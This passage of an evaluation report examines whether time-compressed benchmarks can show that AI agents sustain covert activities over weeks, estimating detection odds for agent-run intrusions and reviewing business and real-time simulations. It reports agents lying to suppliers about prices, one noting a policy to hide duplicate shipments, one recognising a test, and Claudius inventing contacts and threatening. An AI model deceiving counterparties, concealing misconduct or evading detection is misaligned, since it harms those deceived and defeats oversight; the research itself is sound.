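A person who did 20 hours of work in eight-hour days would finish 52 hours after starting, with a 90% chance of having gone undiscovered. For agents that took as long as the median runs on Zero Energy, the chances would be 92% with GPT-6 Astra (42.6 hours) and 97% with GPT-6.2 Astra (15.4 hours). Agents could also work through nights and weekends. A 15.4-hour attack that began at six in the evening would end at about 9:25 the next morning, when the staff of a company without a night shift were just getting to work. A 42.6-hour attack that began on Friday evening would be over by Sunday lunchtime.

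This calculation's weak point is again the constant rate, which comes from intrusions by people, many of whom tried to avoid notice. If discovery depends on conspicuous acts rather than elapsed time, speed doesn't make an agent less likely to be noticed, and packing two weeks of such acts into 15 hours may cause a burst of alerts that is easier to recognise. The agent's advantage is then that defenders have less time to act on what they notice. Automatic responses or analysts on duty all night would remove much of that advantage. Kutscher advises companies to treat even minor alerts as urgent, because criminal groups now hand over access within seconds.

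Many organisations are not so well prepared. In 48% of the cases Mandiant investigated in 2025, the first evidence of the break-in came from outside the organisation. For organisations like these, a range without defenders may be a fairly realistic model of the first day or two of an attack.

How much speed can achieve also depends on what the attacker wants:

| Goal | Can speed replace stealth? |
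|---|---|
| Copying a particular file or database | Yes, if the transfer ends before anyone responds |
| Destroying data, or locking it for a ransom | Largely, because the damage reveals the attack anyway |
| Stealing a password for later use | Only until the owner changes it |
| Reading a company's communications for months | No |
| Holding a job under a false identity | No |
| Running an AI model on hijacked machines | Only if new copies appear faster than the owners remove old ones |

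Real attackers seem to divide in this way. Kutscher reports that criminal groups have optimised for immediate impact, while spies and insiders have optimised for persistence. Spies and North Korean IT workers, whose median dwell time is 122 days, want information or wages that arrive over months. An AI agent can't speed that up, because the messages a spy would read next month haven't been written yet.

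The Last Ones ends with stolen data, so its result carries over fairly well to a quick theft from a poorly monitored company. Zero Energy is harder to classify because its goal is a password, which is only useful for doing something else, and a company that discovered the theft would change it. An agent that needed 15 hours to get the password would still have to use it before the company changed it. Speed might be enough if the agent then copied a single research file, but if the goal were to follow the research for a year, success in the range would cover only the start of the activity.

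Speed also helps an agent less when it repeats the attack on other companies. The first company may discover a fast theft only after the data are gone, but the traces remain in its logs, and it can warn others. If an agent attacked 50 companies one after another at 15.4 hours each, the campaign would last 32 days, so the later victims could have weeks to prepare.

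## Benchmarks that simulate weeks or a year

The cyber ranges contain almost no waiting, so an agent never has to plan around a delivery that is days away or money that hasn't arrived yet. Other tests include such delays, using a simulated clock. These tests involve vending machines, online shops and prediction markets rather than dangerous activities, but an agent that had to pay its own server bills for two months would need many of the same skills.

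### A vending machine and a misread delivery date

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave an agent $500 and a vending machine to run. The agent looked up products and wholesalers online, ordered by email, and told a second agent to stock the machine, set prices and collect the cash. A language model wrote the wholesalers' replies, which arrived the next simulated day, and the goods came a few days after an order. Each action moved the clock forward 5 minutes to 5 hours, or the agent could skip to the next morning. The agent paid a $2 daily fee for the machine, and a run ended early if it couldn't pay the fee ten days in a row.

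A run could last 2,000 messages, which took 5 to 10 real hours and about 25 million tokens. The token count exaggerates how much the agent had to remember, because most of it was text the model had already read. At every step, the harness gave the model up to 30,000 tokens of its most recent history. For anything older, the agent had to rely on its own notes.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average net worth of $2,218 over five runs. The one person who tried the task reached $844 in five hours. But Sonnet sold nothing in its worst run, and every model, on average, stopped making sales before its runs ended.

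In Sonnet's shortest run, the agent believed that its goods had arrived when they were still on the way, so its attempts to stock the machine failed. It then wrongly concluded that ten days without sales would end the business, searched for a support team that didn't exist, and announced that it was closing down. When the $2 fee kept leaving its account, it tried to contact the FBI. The episode covered about 18 simulated days. A test with instant delivery could not have produced this failure, because it began with a mistake about goods still in transit.

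Backlund and Petersson found no clear correlation between failures and the moment when the context window filled up, and they suggest that memory limits were not the cause. This is evidence against the explanation that agents break down when the window fills, but it doesn't rule out forgetting. An agent with a full window keeps losing old text at every step, so it could lack a line it needs at any later point. The failures they saw included forgotten orders.

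### A full year

The 2,000-message limit meant that a busy agent covered fewer simulated days than an idle one. *Vending-Bench 2*, from Backlund and Petersson's company Andon Labs, instead runs for a simulated year, which takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, unless the agent goes bankrupt. It scores only the final bank balance. Suppliers may try to cheat the agent, deliver late or go out of business, and customers can demand refunds at any time. The agent also has better tools for notes and reminders.

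Andon Labs averages five runs per model. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with $15,515, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) added six-run averages of $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Opus 4.6 had led with just over $8,000 when it came out in February, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, so the leading score nearly doubled in about seven months.

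The agents also seem to stay active for longer. In the first version, all the leading models used their tools much less after about 120 simulated days. In the second, Andon Labs reports that the top models use tools at a steady rate all year and show no sign of getting worse. The reminders and note-taking tools may explain some of the improvement, but in practical use it matters little whether the model or the harness keeps the agent working.

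The year-end balance alone is a poor measure of coherence because it also depends on how well the agent bargains. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could earn roughly $63,000 a year, about four times Astra's result. An agent could keep track of every order for twelve months and still fall far short of that if it overpaid for goods such as cola.

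An agent could also score poorly because it recognises the test. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, relays an account by Andon Labs in which Claude Fable 5.2 did so and recalled details of the simulation from the published paper. The agent assumed that a supplier's collapse was staged and that customers' complaints were test questions. It ordered in small quantities, missed the wholesale discounts, and finished twelfth. The account is second-hand and doesn't establish that the suspicion caused the low score. A simulated year gives an agent many more chances to notice something artificial than a simulated afternoon does, and an agent that notices may act differently from one that believes the business is real.

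### Paying for information in minutes

In *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), an agent starts with ¥100,000 and runs up to four online shops for a simulated year. Each working day has 600 minutes, from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. Almost every action uses some of them, including looking things up, as in a real business. Checking the bank balance takes 10 minutes, sending a message takes 30 and opening a shop takes 60. An agent that checks its bank, its warehouse and one shop every morning uses more than 18 working days a year on these checks. The model's thinking takes no simulated time, so a slow model is not penalized.

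A run may last up to 4,000 turns, or about 11 per simulated day. A turn is one reply from the model and can contain several actions. No run reached the cap. The longest of the 90 runs took 3,599 turns, and every run ended either in bankruptcy or at the end of the year.

The main difficulty is that money arrives late. The agent pays for goods immediately, but after it sells and ships them, the platform holds the revenue for nine days and then moves it to a wallet, from which the agent must withdraw it. In Fan and colleagues' worked example, an order costing ¥2,447 brings in its first cash on day 16. The run ends if the bank account is overdrawn ten mornings in a row, even if the shops are profitable.

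Ten of the 90 runs ended in bankruptcy. GPT-5.5 went bankrupt on day 17 in two of its five runs, before any revenue had reached it, so it must have run out of cash by day 8. If the two bankruptcies count as zero, its other three runs averaged about ¥1.2 million, which would be close to the best model's result. Seventeen runs were overdrawn on a total of 177 mornings. On 66 of those mornings, the wallet held enough to cover the shortfall, and the agent only had to withdraw it.

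These are failures to plan around a wait, and they would not appear in a compressed run with instant payment. An agent that pays for its own servers could fail the same way while waiting for a payment company to release its earnings.

GPT-5.6 Sol finished first among the 18 models, turning its ¥100,000 into an average of ¥1.43 million. Claude Fable 5 came second with ¥805,000, and Qwen3.5-Plus finished last with about ¥1,100 after going bankrupt in four of its five runs. Customers' purchases follow a fixed formula, so two runs with identical actions would earn the same amount. The large differences between runs of the same model therefore come almost entirely from the agent's actions.

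Few of the agents learned much from a year of trading. Fan and colleagues looked at repeat orders of the same product from the same honest supplier and measured how far each price exceeded the lowest the agent had already paid there. An agent that pays ¥10, then ¥9, then ¥8 never overpays by this measure, while one that pays ¥8, then ¥9, then ¥10 overpays twice. They then divided each agent's average overpayment by the average expected if the same prices had come in random order. A ratio below 1 means the agent is building on earlier deals. The median was 1.37, and 16 of the 18 models scored above 1, so they overpaid by more than they would have with their prices in random order.

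Forgetting is one possible reason. When the context reached 120,000 tokens, the harness deleted the oldest exchanges until it had freed about 60,000, which happened roughly 17 times per run. The agents knew about this rule and could save up to 20 notes, but they used only 2.1% of their actions for notes. The experiment cannot show whether better notes would have helped. Only Qwen3.8-Max-Preview clearly improved over the year. It is made by Alibaba, where most of the researchers work. They have published their code, so others can check the result.

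Fan and colleagues use a fixed program to make every supplier's pricing decisions, and a language model only puts them into words. They chose this because an eloquent agent can talk a supplier played entirely by a language model into selling below its own minimum. The same could happen with a simulated approval, such as when a second model plays the cloud provider's identity reviewer in a test of replication. The agent would then pass by persuading a chatbot, which is probably easier than satisfying a fraud team with rules to follow.

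### Eight jobs in a replayed world

In the business simulations, the agent mainly has to decide what to do each day. *ReLiveGym* replays events and puts more weight on when to act. Its eight tasks use data from March 2026 onwards, after the known training cut-off of the models that Jin and colleagues tested, so an agent can't remember the outcomes from its training data.

| Task | Simulated period | What the agent must do | When it must act |
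|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout news detection | Four weeks, repeated with three sets of markets | Warn of a sudden price move in a prediction market | In the 24 hours before the move |
| Forecast portfolio | 31 days | Keep up-to-date probabilities for 60 questions | Any time, but good forecasts count for longer if early |
| Resolution detection | 45 days, repeated with three sets of questions | Report that a question has been settled | As close to the settling event as possible |
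| Popularity prediction | 30 days | Recommend Reddit posts that will attract at least 50 comments | Within six hours of posting |
| Daily digest | 30 days | List ten popular posts from the day before | Once a day |
| Market price check | 14 days | Report three prices | Every hour |
| Web filing | Two months | Enter companies' results in a web form | Before the stock market next opens |
| Web broker operations | 14 days | Place protective orders and answer demands for more funds | Within two or four hours |

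The scoring turns bad timing into lost credit. In resolution detection, the agent gets one chance per question. If the event that settles the question happens at hour *t*\* and the agent makes a correct claim at hour *t*, it earns

$$
\text{credit}=\begin{cases}e^{-(t^*-t)/12} & \text{if the claim is early}\\ e^{-(t-t^*)/48} & \text{if the claim is late}\end{cases}
$$

leaving aside a short grace period. A claim made a day too early earns 14%, and one made a day too late earns 61%. An agent that answered every question on the first afternoon, as a compressed run without a calendar would require, would get almost nothing even if all its answers were right.

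The clock moves only when the agent waits, so searching and thinking take no simulated time. Jin and colleagues consider this acceptable because their agents act rarely over several weeks. Each run has a fixed spending limit for the model and stops when the money runs out. The agent receives a daily statement of the remaining balance. In most tasks the harness keeps 60,000 tokens of context and drops the oldest text first, but never the original instruction.

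### Three ways to wake up

Jin and colleagues compared sleep timers, watcher programs and scheduled jobs. A watcher program might, for example, hand control back to the agent when it finds a headline containing "Fed". For scheduled jobs, the researchers set a minimum schedule, such as every six hours, that the agent can add to but not otherwise change.

No method was best on every task. These are the average scores of GPT-5.6 Terra, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, on four of the tasks. Each task has its own scale, so scores are comparable only within a row.

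| Task | Sleep | Watcher | Scheduled jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout news detection | 10.2 | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| Forecast portfolio | 16.6 | 34.2 | −5.4 |
| Web filing | 23.3 | 70.9 | 83.1 |
| Web broker operations | 71.4 | 59.5 | 64.2 |

An agent that always stated the average rate of "yes" answers would score 0 on the forecasting task, so Terra with scheduled jobs did worse than that. Jin and colleagues explain that agents on the schedule woke most often and pushed their forecasts further towards certainty each time, which made them overconfident. Waiting can therefore affect a result even when nothing in the outside world responds to the agent, because dividing the same month into more wake-ups gives the agent more chances to move away from a sensible forecast.

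Waking often also uses up the budget quickly. Terra's scheduled runs on the broker task ran out of budget after an average of 73% of the two weeks. On popularity prediction, Claude Haiku 4.5 with scheduled jobs got through only 23% of the month.

The sleep method failed worst on the two browser tasks, where agents sometimes let entire days pass without doing any useful work. When Jin and colleagues compared all eight models, scheduled jobs did better on both tasks. Likewise, Claude Haiku's accuracy on the daily digest was 42% with sleep and 96% with scheduled jobs. This comparison slightly overstates the agent's ability, because the researchers' schedule already included the daily wake-up. But anyone who deploys an agent can also write a schedule in a few minutes, so oversleeping is weak evidence that an agent couldn't carry on a dangerous activity for weeks.

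### Good runs and bad runs of the same agent

Jin and colleagues also found that, on every task, differences between repeated runs with the same model and wake-up method accounted for more of the variation in scores than either the choice of model or the choice of wake-up method. They included only the five strongest models for each task, which makes the models look more alike than the full set of eight would. Even so, scores for a single set-up sometimes varied very widely between runs. GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest of OpenAI's models in the study, averaged 68% on the hourly price check with the sleep method, with a standard deviation of 43 percentage points. With scheduled jobs, it averaged 99%, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points.

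Some of this is luck in individual decisions, such as whether to send a particular alert, and a longer test would even it out. The rest comes from habits that last the whole run. An agent that settles on sleeping too long gets hundreds of decisions wrong for the same reason, so adding events to the test doesn't average the errors out. Jin and colleagues treat such habits as part of the difficulty of long tasks rather than as noise, which seems right.

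Testers who run an agent only a few times can easily miss these habits. If one run in five goes badly wrong, three runs will all look fine 51% of the time.

### How the agents failed

In the most striking failure, Claude Haiku delivered its daily digest for a week, slept for three weeks, and then tried to hand in all the missing digests on the last day. The instruction to deliver one a day was in its context the whole time, so losing the text can't explain the failure. In another run, an agent on a schedule decided on its own to wait for more comments and missed its notifications.

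Other runs did badly from the start. On popularity prediction, agents with the sleep method usually picked an interval at the beginning and kept it, and the typical interval changed by less than an hour from week to week. One Qwen3.7-Plus run that woke every 12 hours scored 5.5, while runs that woke every 6 hours scored 38. Credit for a post falls steadily to zero over six hours, so if posts arrive evenly and the agent recommends the right ones as soon as it wakes, the 6-hour agent can earn at most half the credit on average and the 12-hour agent a quarter. The schedule alone would explain a twofold difference, so the sevenfold gap suggests that the 12-hour run had other problems. One scheduled Qwen run woke on time but did nothing each time.

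One agent worked well and then abruptly stopped. Others stuck consistently to a bad plan, so consistency doesn't guarantee that an agent understands its situation correctly. Neither kind of failure looks much like the gradual loss of coherence one might expect over a long activity.

The detailed records also show some good planning. One market in the breakout task concerned American interest rates. On 6 March, Terra expected that day's employment figures to move the price, slept until 13:40, and filed its warning a minute before the price dropped. Luna had missed an earlier jump in the same market by sleeping from one midnight to the next. Jin and colleagues saw agents anticipate the employment figures in only four runs of the two models, none of which used scheduled jobs. A fixed schedule prevents the worst oversleeping, but it may give an agent less reason to think about when to wake.

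Feedback corrected some of the early mistakes. Jin and colleagues started three agents at once, accepted each day's output only from the one with the best record so far, and dropped the weaker ones on days 2 and 7. This raised the average score in all six set-ups they tested on popularity prediction and cost 1.6 times as much on average. It brought no consistent gain on breakout news, where a bad start was not the main problem. Giving a single agent a daily record of its results helped less reliably. In a covert activity, two of the three agents would leave traces for no benefit.

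### A year without an investigator

A simulated year strains an agent's coherence less than its length suggests. GPT-5.6 Sol took an average of 1,367 turns to run a shop for a year, fewer than four a day, and Claude Opus 4.7 needed only 432. These agents have to stay coherent over several hundred or a few thousand decisions, which an agent debugging software may also have to do in one long session. The simulated calendar adds obligations with dates, such as deliveries on the way, money due next week, and a report that must go out tomorrow. Success on these tasks is good evidence that an agent can keep track of these obligations using limited context and notes, while an hour-long run with instant approvals provides no such evidence.

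The evidence for compressing time is strongest for tasks in which the agent watches events and reports on them. The first condition for skipping a wait without changing the result was that events during the wait don't depend on what the agent did. *ReLiveGym* meets this condition by design because it replays past events. When an agent warns that a price is about to move, the price doesn't react, which is realistic enough for one small observer. A replay would not be realistic for an intruder, because an administrator might respond to the intrusion by changing the passwords.

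The business simulations respond to the agent's actions. Prices affect sales, and in *E-Commerce Bench* suppliers keep a record of past deals. But none of these tests includes an investigator looking for the agent, even though some agents behave in ways an investigator would want to know about. In Andon Labs' September runs, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results to a new supplier as its previous distributor's prices. In another run, it told a new supplier that it was already paying a discounted price that its supplier had refused to give, and the new supplier matched it. Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes that its standing policy was to hide duplicate shipments.

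That last case matters for activities that run for weeks, because a note can let an agent continue misconduct however many times it loses its context. The note is also a written record of intent that a human supervisor could read, so misconduct on a rented server would be easier to prove if the agent kept such notes than if it forgot.

High scores in these tests are therefore very weak evidence that an agent can stay undetected. If the daily risk of detection were constant and matched the spies' median dwell time of 122 days, even an agent that never failed at its work would go undetected for a year only about 13% of the time.

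In the simulations, the agent's harness also keeps running and its notes don't get lost, although the software that Jung and colleagues built shuts the agent down between simulated days. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* goes beyond simulation by having agents start businesses in the real world, where they have to wait for real customers.

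## Experiments that vary the clock and the agent's memory

A simulated year shows how an agent behaves under only one clock. To find out whether the clock changes the result, researchers have to run the same agent on the same tasks under at least two clocks. Several groups have done this. Some skipped idle time, as a compressed run does with external waits, and others paused the environment while the model was thinking. The two changes had very different effects on the results.

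### A clock that jumps only when nothing is running

The most direct comparison comes from Jung and colleagues. To decide when the clock runs and when it jumps, their SCLATE software repeats these steps:

1. It records the simulated time, the state of the environment and the agent's actions so far.
2. It collects the next event from every source that has one. The benchmark might supply an incoming email, and the harness a scheduled job.
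3. If the agent or a background job is busy, the clock moves on by the real time that has passed. An event that falls due goes out at once, even in the middle of the agent's work.
4. If nothing is busy, the clock jumps to the earliest event on the list. If the list is empty, the run ends.

The jump is safe only if nothing can change the list while everything is idle. Jung and colleagues assume this by design. It holds for the scenarios in their comparison because each scenario's writer decided beforehand what each message would say and how long after the agent's action it would arrive.

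In one scenario, the agent emails four people about a film night and tells the user which day it has chosen. The message to the user starts four timers, and the replies arrive 107, 159, 189 and 200 seconds later. When the agent finishes its turn, the clock jumps 102 seconds to the first reply. It then runs in real time while the agent books a cab, and jumps twice more, by 15 and 18 seconds, before later replies. The scenario covers 334 simulated seconds and takes 201 real seconds.

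### Fifty scenarios under three set-ups

Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026), in *Gaia2*, published the film night and 799 other scenarios, all set in a simulated phone with email, a calendar and other apps. Events can arrive while the agent is still working. Jung and colleagues took 25 scenarios from the "Time" category, which test whether an agent acts by a deadline, and 25 from "Adaptability", which test whether it responds to changes. They ran each one seven times in three set-ups, or 1,050 runs in total:

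- the original Gaia2 software;
- SCLATE with a clock that only runs in real time;
- SCLATE with a clock that also jumps.

The second set-up is the important control because it shows whether a difference between the other two comes from the jumps or from the new software.

The pass rates of the three set-ups overlapped. In all three, events arrived in the same order and within two seconds of their scheduled times. Running a scenario once in SCLATE and once in Gaia2 gave different outcomes about as often as running it twice in the same set-up. The 4.3-fold compression mentioned earlier comes from the Time scenarios.

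This is good evidence that a jump over a quiet minute does little harm, but it can't rule out a moderate effect. All the runs used one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, in one harness, Hermes. In a larger test by Jung and colleagues, the same model and harness passed 13.8% of Time scenarios. At about that rate, chance could produce a difference of 7 percentage points between two set-ups with 175 runs each. The clock jumped in only about half of the Time runs, so an effect of 14 points in those runs could have gone unnoticed. The Adaptability scenarios probably add little evidence. In the two that Jung and colleagues trace in detail, the reply comes a second after the agent's message, so there is no wait to skip.

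Jung and colleagues also had to change how Gaia2 ends and grades a run. Gaia2's software judges an agent at its first message to the user, so an agent that sent a progress report before finishing would fail. Under these rules, every Time run in the Gaia2 set-up failed. The researchers instead let all runs continue to the end and graded them in the same way, which made the comparison fair to all three set-ups. Otherwise, a large difference caused by the grading could easily have been mistaken for an effect of the clock.

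### Forty days in six hours

The month-long test used MetaClaw, a benchmark in which an agent helps in a software developer's workspace for 30 workdays spread over 40 calendar days. Its 346 rounds include tasks such as creating a file that follows the project's naming and time-format rules. The agent gets corrective feedback after a wrong answer, so a rule it learns in the first week can help it in the fourth.

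Jung and colleagues completed 100 such runs, one for each combination of ten models and ten harness and memory configurations. The median run took 5.9 hours, about 162 times faster than real time. In one run they describe in detail, 70 jumps skipped 39.5 of the 40 days. There was almost no activity on nights and weekends. The memory system reorganized the stored notes at two in the morning, and the clock stopped jumping for the one second this took.

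They report no uncompressed 40-day run, so they have shown only for short scenarios that skipping time leaves the result unchanged. MetaClaw's original version didn't run for a real month either. It simulated the passing days by writing dates into the prompts. An uncompressed control run would have been slow but not especially expensive, since an idle agent uses few tokens. Even one week in real time would have tested whether waiting overnight has any effect that skipping the night doesn't.

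For MetaClaw itself, the difference would probably be small, because nobody in the simulated office does anything at night that depends on the agent's work. The main omission is exposure to possible outages and software updates outside the simulation. SCLATE gives the simulated date to the harness and the memory system, but the model provider's servers stay on real time, so the agent had about six hours of this exposure instead of 40 days.

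### Restarts with and without memory

SCLATE restarts the agent between simulated workdays. Switching memory on always helped, but the size of the gain varied a lot. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 48.8% of the rounds with memory off, 65.0% with the harness's own memory and 74.0% with an added memory system called GBrain. Haiku 4.5 rose only from 40.2% to 46.0% with the harness's own memory, but reached 69.7% with another added system, Mem0. An evaluator who tested Haiku with only the harness's own memory would have substantially underestimated it.

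In 11 of 50 comparisons, agents with an added memory system scored lower than agents with only the harness's own memory. With memory off, agents could still search transcripts of earlier sessions. Gemini-3.7F did this far more than the other models and had the highest scores with memory off.

These results show how much memory helps an agent that restarts every day. Jung and colleagues didn't run the month as one unbroken session, so there is no baseline for measuring how much the restarts hurt performance.

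The experiments did find one fault that an hour-long test would probably miss. In a separate test of recall across sessions, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 91 with Claude Code's memory and 51 with Hermes's. The Hermes memory has a small size limit and rejects new facts once it is full, so it never stored most of them. Adding Hindsight, a third memory system without such a limit, raised the score to 74. This kind of failure depends on how much the agent has to remember and hardly at all on how many nights pass. A compressed month can therefore reveal it if the tester keeps all the work and removes only the idle time.

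An agent can also learn to use its memory better. Jung and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on the first 20 days of MetaClaw with Claude Code and Mem0. Training raised its accuracy on the last ten days from 10.1% to 21.8%, so a poor result over a simulated month is weak evidence about what the same model could do after some training.

### Stopping the world while the model thinks

In all three set-ups of the Gaia2 comparison, the clock kept running while the model wrote its answer. Many other tests pause the environment while the model writes. According to *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026), agents' usual training environments also pause, which works well for programming and most computer use because little changes there unless the agent acts.

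When an environment changes on its own, pausing it while a model responds can change which model scores higher. Pan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The World Won't Wait* with six types of game, including Snake, Tetris and a Mario game. (This is a different Pan from the one who studied self-replication.) They compared GPT-6.1-sol, a reasoning model that averaged 19 seconds per response, with Jev, a model that picks from a list of actions in about half a second. GPT-6.1-sol was ahead in five of the six types when the games paused during each response, but when the games kept running, it averaged 1.51 points out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.51.

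The reason is easy to see in Snake, where the snake moves every two thirds of a second. In 19 seconds it moves 28 times, so GPT-6.1-sol would be choosing a turn for a position the snake left long ago. Even a response in under a second can come too late. In one recorded game, the model took 0.82 seconds to choose a safe turn. The snake moved down a row before the turn took effect, and then hit an obstacle.

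Speed alone was also not enough to score well. The fastest model in the study responded in a quarter of a second and averaged 7.42, while the model with the best live average, 16.62, took 0.82 seconds.

Froger and colleagues found a similar reversal in Gaia2's Time scenarios. The simulated clock normally runs while the model generates text, but they also tested an "instant" mode without this delay. GPT-5 with high reasoning effort passed none of the scenarios under the normal clock but beat Claude Sonnet 4 in instant mode. *Realtime-Bench*, which has the wall, paused and token clocks mentioned earlier, contains 50 tasks on imitation websites and in games. *Gym-Anything-RT* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) uses 100 small visual games, such as entering a code on a keyboard whose keys keep moving.

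| Study | Model | World stops while the model thinks | World keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Froger and colleagues, Time scenarios | GPT-5, high effort | 34.4% | 0.0% |
| Froger and colleagues, Time scenarios | Claude Sonnet 4 | 26.7% | 8.1% |
| *Realtime-Bench* | Claude Opus 5, high effort | 70% | 14% |
| *Realtime-Bench* | Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | 70% | 24% |
| Aggarwal and Welleck | GPT-6 Astra, very high effort | 75% | 9% |

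Aggarwal and Welleck also slowed the games down without stopping them. Astra's success rate rose from 9% at normal speed to 17% at a quarter of the speed, 48% at a sixteenth and 57% at a sixty-fourth. Since the games were otherwise the same, most of Astra's failures at normal speed happened because it was too slow, not because it couldn't solve the task.

More reasoning can lower an agent's score when time passes while it thinks. As Froger and colleagues raised GPT-5's reasoning effort from minimal to low to high, its success rate rose from 31.9% to 52.7% to 69.2% on ordinary multi-step tasks but fell from 5.2% to 2.3% to 0.0% on the Time scenarios.

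The token clock in *Realtime-Bench* helps to explain such losses. It advances one simulated second for every 64 tokens the model writes, however fast the host is. Under this clock, Claude Opus 5 scored 30% at high effort, compared with 14% under the wall clock and 70% under the paused clock. Faster hosting would therefore recover only part of the loss, at least at the chosen rate of tokens per second. At low effort, the model scored 44% under the token clock, so writing less helped.

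When a model's provider has an outage or limits the rate of requests, the software built by Froger and colleagues pauses the simulation, then moves the clock forward by a simulated response time. A model's slow thinking still counts against it, but it doesn't lose points because a server was down.

### Preparing for fast events

These live scores can underestimate an agent that has time to prepare. When Aggarwal and Welleck let Astra write code, its live success rate rose from 9% to 31%. In the keyboard game, it wrote a script that found the moving keys and clicked them within 0.2 seconds. Pan and colleagues had GPT-6.1-sol study Jev's failures between games and write instructions for Jev. After two rounds, Jev's average rose from 13.51 to 24.19 without any help during play. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025) describes an agent that combines quick reactions with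 slower planning. As time pressure rose, this agent beat agents that did only one of the two.

An intruder who waits three days for an administrator to log in has plenty of time to write such a script. A tester who leaves out the wait should therefore let the agent work before skipping ahead. SCLATE does this by never moving the clock forward in a jump while the agent is busy.

Slow responses may also matter less outside games. On the website tasks in *Realtime-Bench*, which include winning a live auction, Astra succeeded 52.2% of the time, compared with 7.3% for human participants, perhaps because people needed longer to understand the rules. In the games, people reached 72.0% and the best agent 31.7%.

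### Two effects of different sizes

Skipping idle time and pausing the world while the agent thinks are separate changes, and a test can make either one alone. SCLATE skips idle time, but its clock keeps running while the agent thinks. The paused games stop the world while the agent thinks but don't skip idle time. ReLiveGym does both, since its clock moves only when the agent waits.

Pausing the clock while the model responds matters more when the world changes quickly relative to the model's response time. In the example of the agent renting a server, a 19-second response is about 0.01% of the two-day identity check, so the pause would change almost nothing. The same 19 seconds could affect the outcome if security software blocks a suspicious program within seconds or a login code expires after half a minute.

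A tester could also speed up the whole activity, but this would be unfair to the agent. At SCLATE's median speed-up of 162 times, a 19-second response would take 51 simulated minutes. Pan and colleagues ran games at only 1.5 and 2 times normal speed, and scores generally fell. A tester can avoid the problem by speeding up only the idle periods.

Even in a world that stands still, removing a delay can change which model wins if there is a deadline. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Timely Machine*, gave models of different sizes a fixed amount of time to play text adventures, and added a delay after every action. If a model needs *g* seconds to choose an action and the game then takes *d* seconds to respond, the number of actions that fit into a time budget *B* is

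$$N=\frac{B}{g+d}.$$

In a hypothetical example, a small model needs 1 second per action, a large one needs 4, and both have 1,000 seconds. Without a delay, the small model gets 1,000 actions and the large one 250. With a 50-second delay added to each action, they get 19 and 18, so the quality of each action matters much more.

Ma and colleagues found that delays can change which model does better. Under short time budgets with no delay, a model with 8 billion parameters beat one with 32 billion in one of the four games, but the larger model did best in all four when delays were about 50 seconds. An agent that has to earn money before its server bill is due also has a time budget, so a test that removes the waits could favour a fast, careless model over a slower one that would do better in reality.

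### An opponent who uses the wait

Neither kind of experiment covers someone who studies the agent's traces while the agent is idle. SCLATE can jump over idle time because nothing that happens then changes the coming events. A security analyst might change them, for example by spending the weekend comparing the agent's odd login on Friday with older records, then resetting the passwords on Monday. This would break two of the four conditions for a harmless skip, because events during the wait would depend on the agent's earlier actions and an observer would be gathering evidence.

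SCLATE lets a tester add events that depend on the agent's behaviour. For example, a rule could reset all passwords on Monday if the agent had caused more than ten failed logins. But as with the fraud team's review in the server example, the tester would have to know beforehand what the analyst would notice.

A second model could play the analyst. If it worked in real time, the clock could not jump during its shifts, so 30 eight-hour shifts would take ten days of real time instead of six hours. The tester could instead let the model read a day's records in ten minutes and then move the clock to the evening, but would need to justify assuming that the model had learned as much as a human analyst learns in a shift.

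Pausing a game doesn't help here, because it gives the agent unlimited time to think while the opponent and everything else in the game are frozen.

A direct test would put the same agent in the same defended network twice, once with a real two-week gap in its activity and once with a jump, and compare how often its access survives. None of these studies includes one. Defenders would usually learn more during the real gap, though they might also close an alert without reading it or delete old records. The Gaia2 comparison could not have detected such a difference, because nobody in its scenarios is trying to catch the agent.

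## Agents observed over real days, weeks and months

Some agents have worked over real weeks, including the waits between tasks. Most of them ran small businesses openly, with human help, so they provide evidence about coherence over calendar time but not about hiding activity. The evidence about detection comes from a few other cases in which agents took unauthorized actions.

### A shop in an office

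In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs let an agent run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the shop as a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, was Claude Sonnet 3.7 with tools for searching the web, writing to customers and changing prices. Its context window could not hold a month of history, so it kept notes on information such as its cash balance.

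Andon Labs' staff restocked the shop for an hourly fee. They also played the wholesaler without telling the agent, Claudius, whose email tool couldn't send real emails. The shop ran over real days with real customers, but Claudius never had to deal with a supplier outside the experiment.

Claudius lost money. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, but Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, gave goods away, and for a time told people to send payments to an account it had made up. An agent could make any of these mistakes on its first afternoon, so a compressed run could have revealed them.

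One failure took several days to appear. An employee questioned the point of a 25% staff discount when 99% of customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced a plan to end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. In a test that ended at the announcement, Claudius would have appeared to have corrected its mistake.

On 31 March, Claudius reported discussing restocking with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to look for another restocking service. Overnight, it claimed to have signed its contract in person at the Simpsons' home address. The next morning, it promised to deliver goods itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When staff objected, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. It then realised that the date was 1 April and recorded a meeting, which never took place, where security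 had explained the episode as an April Fool's joke. After that, it went back to running the shop.

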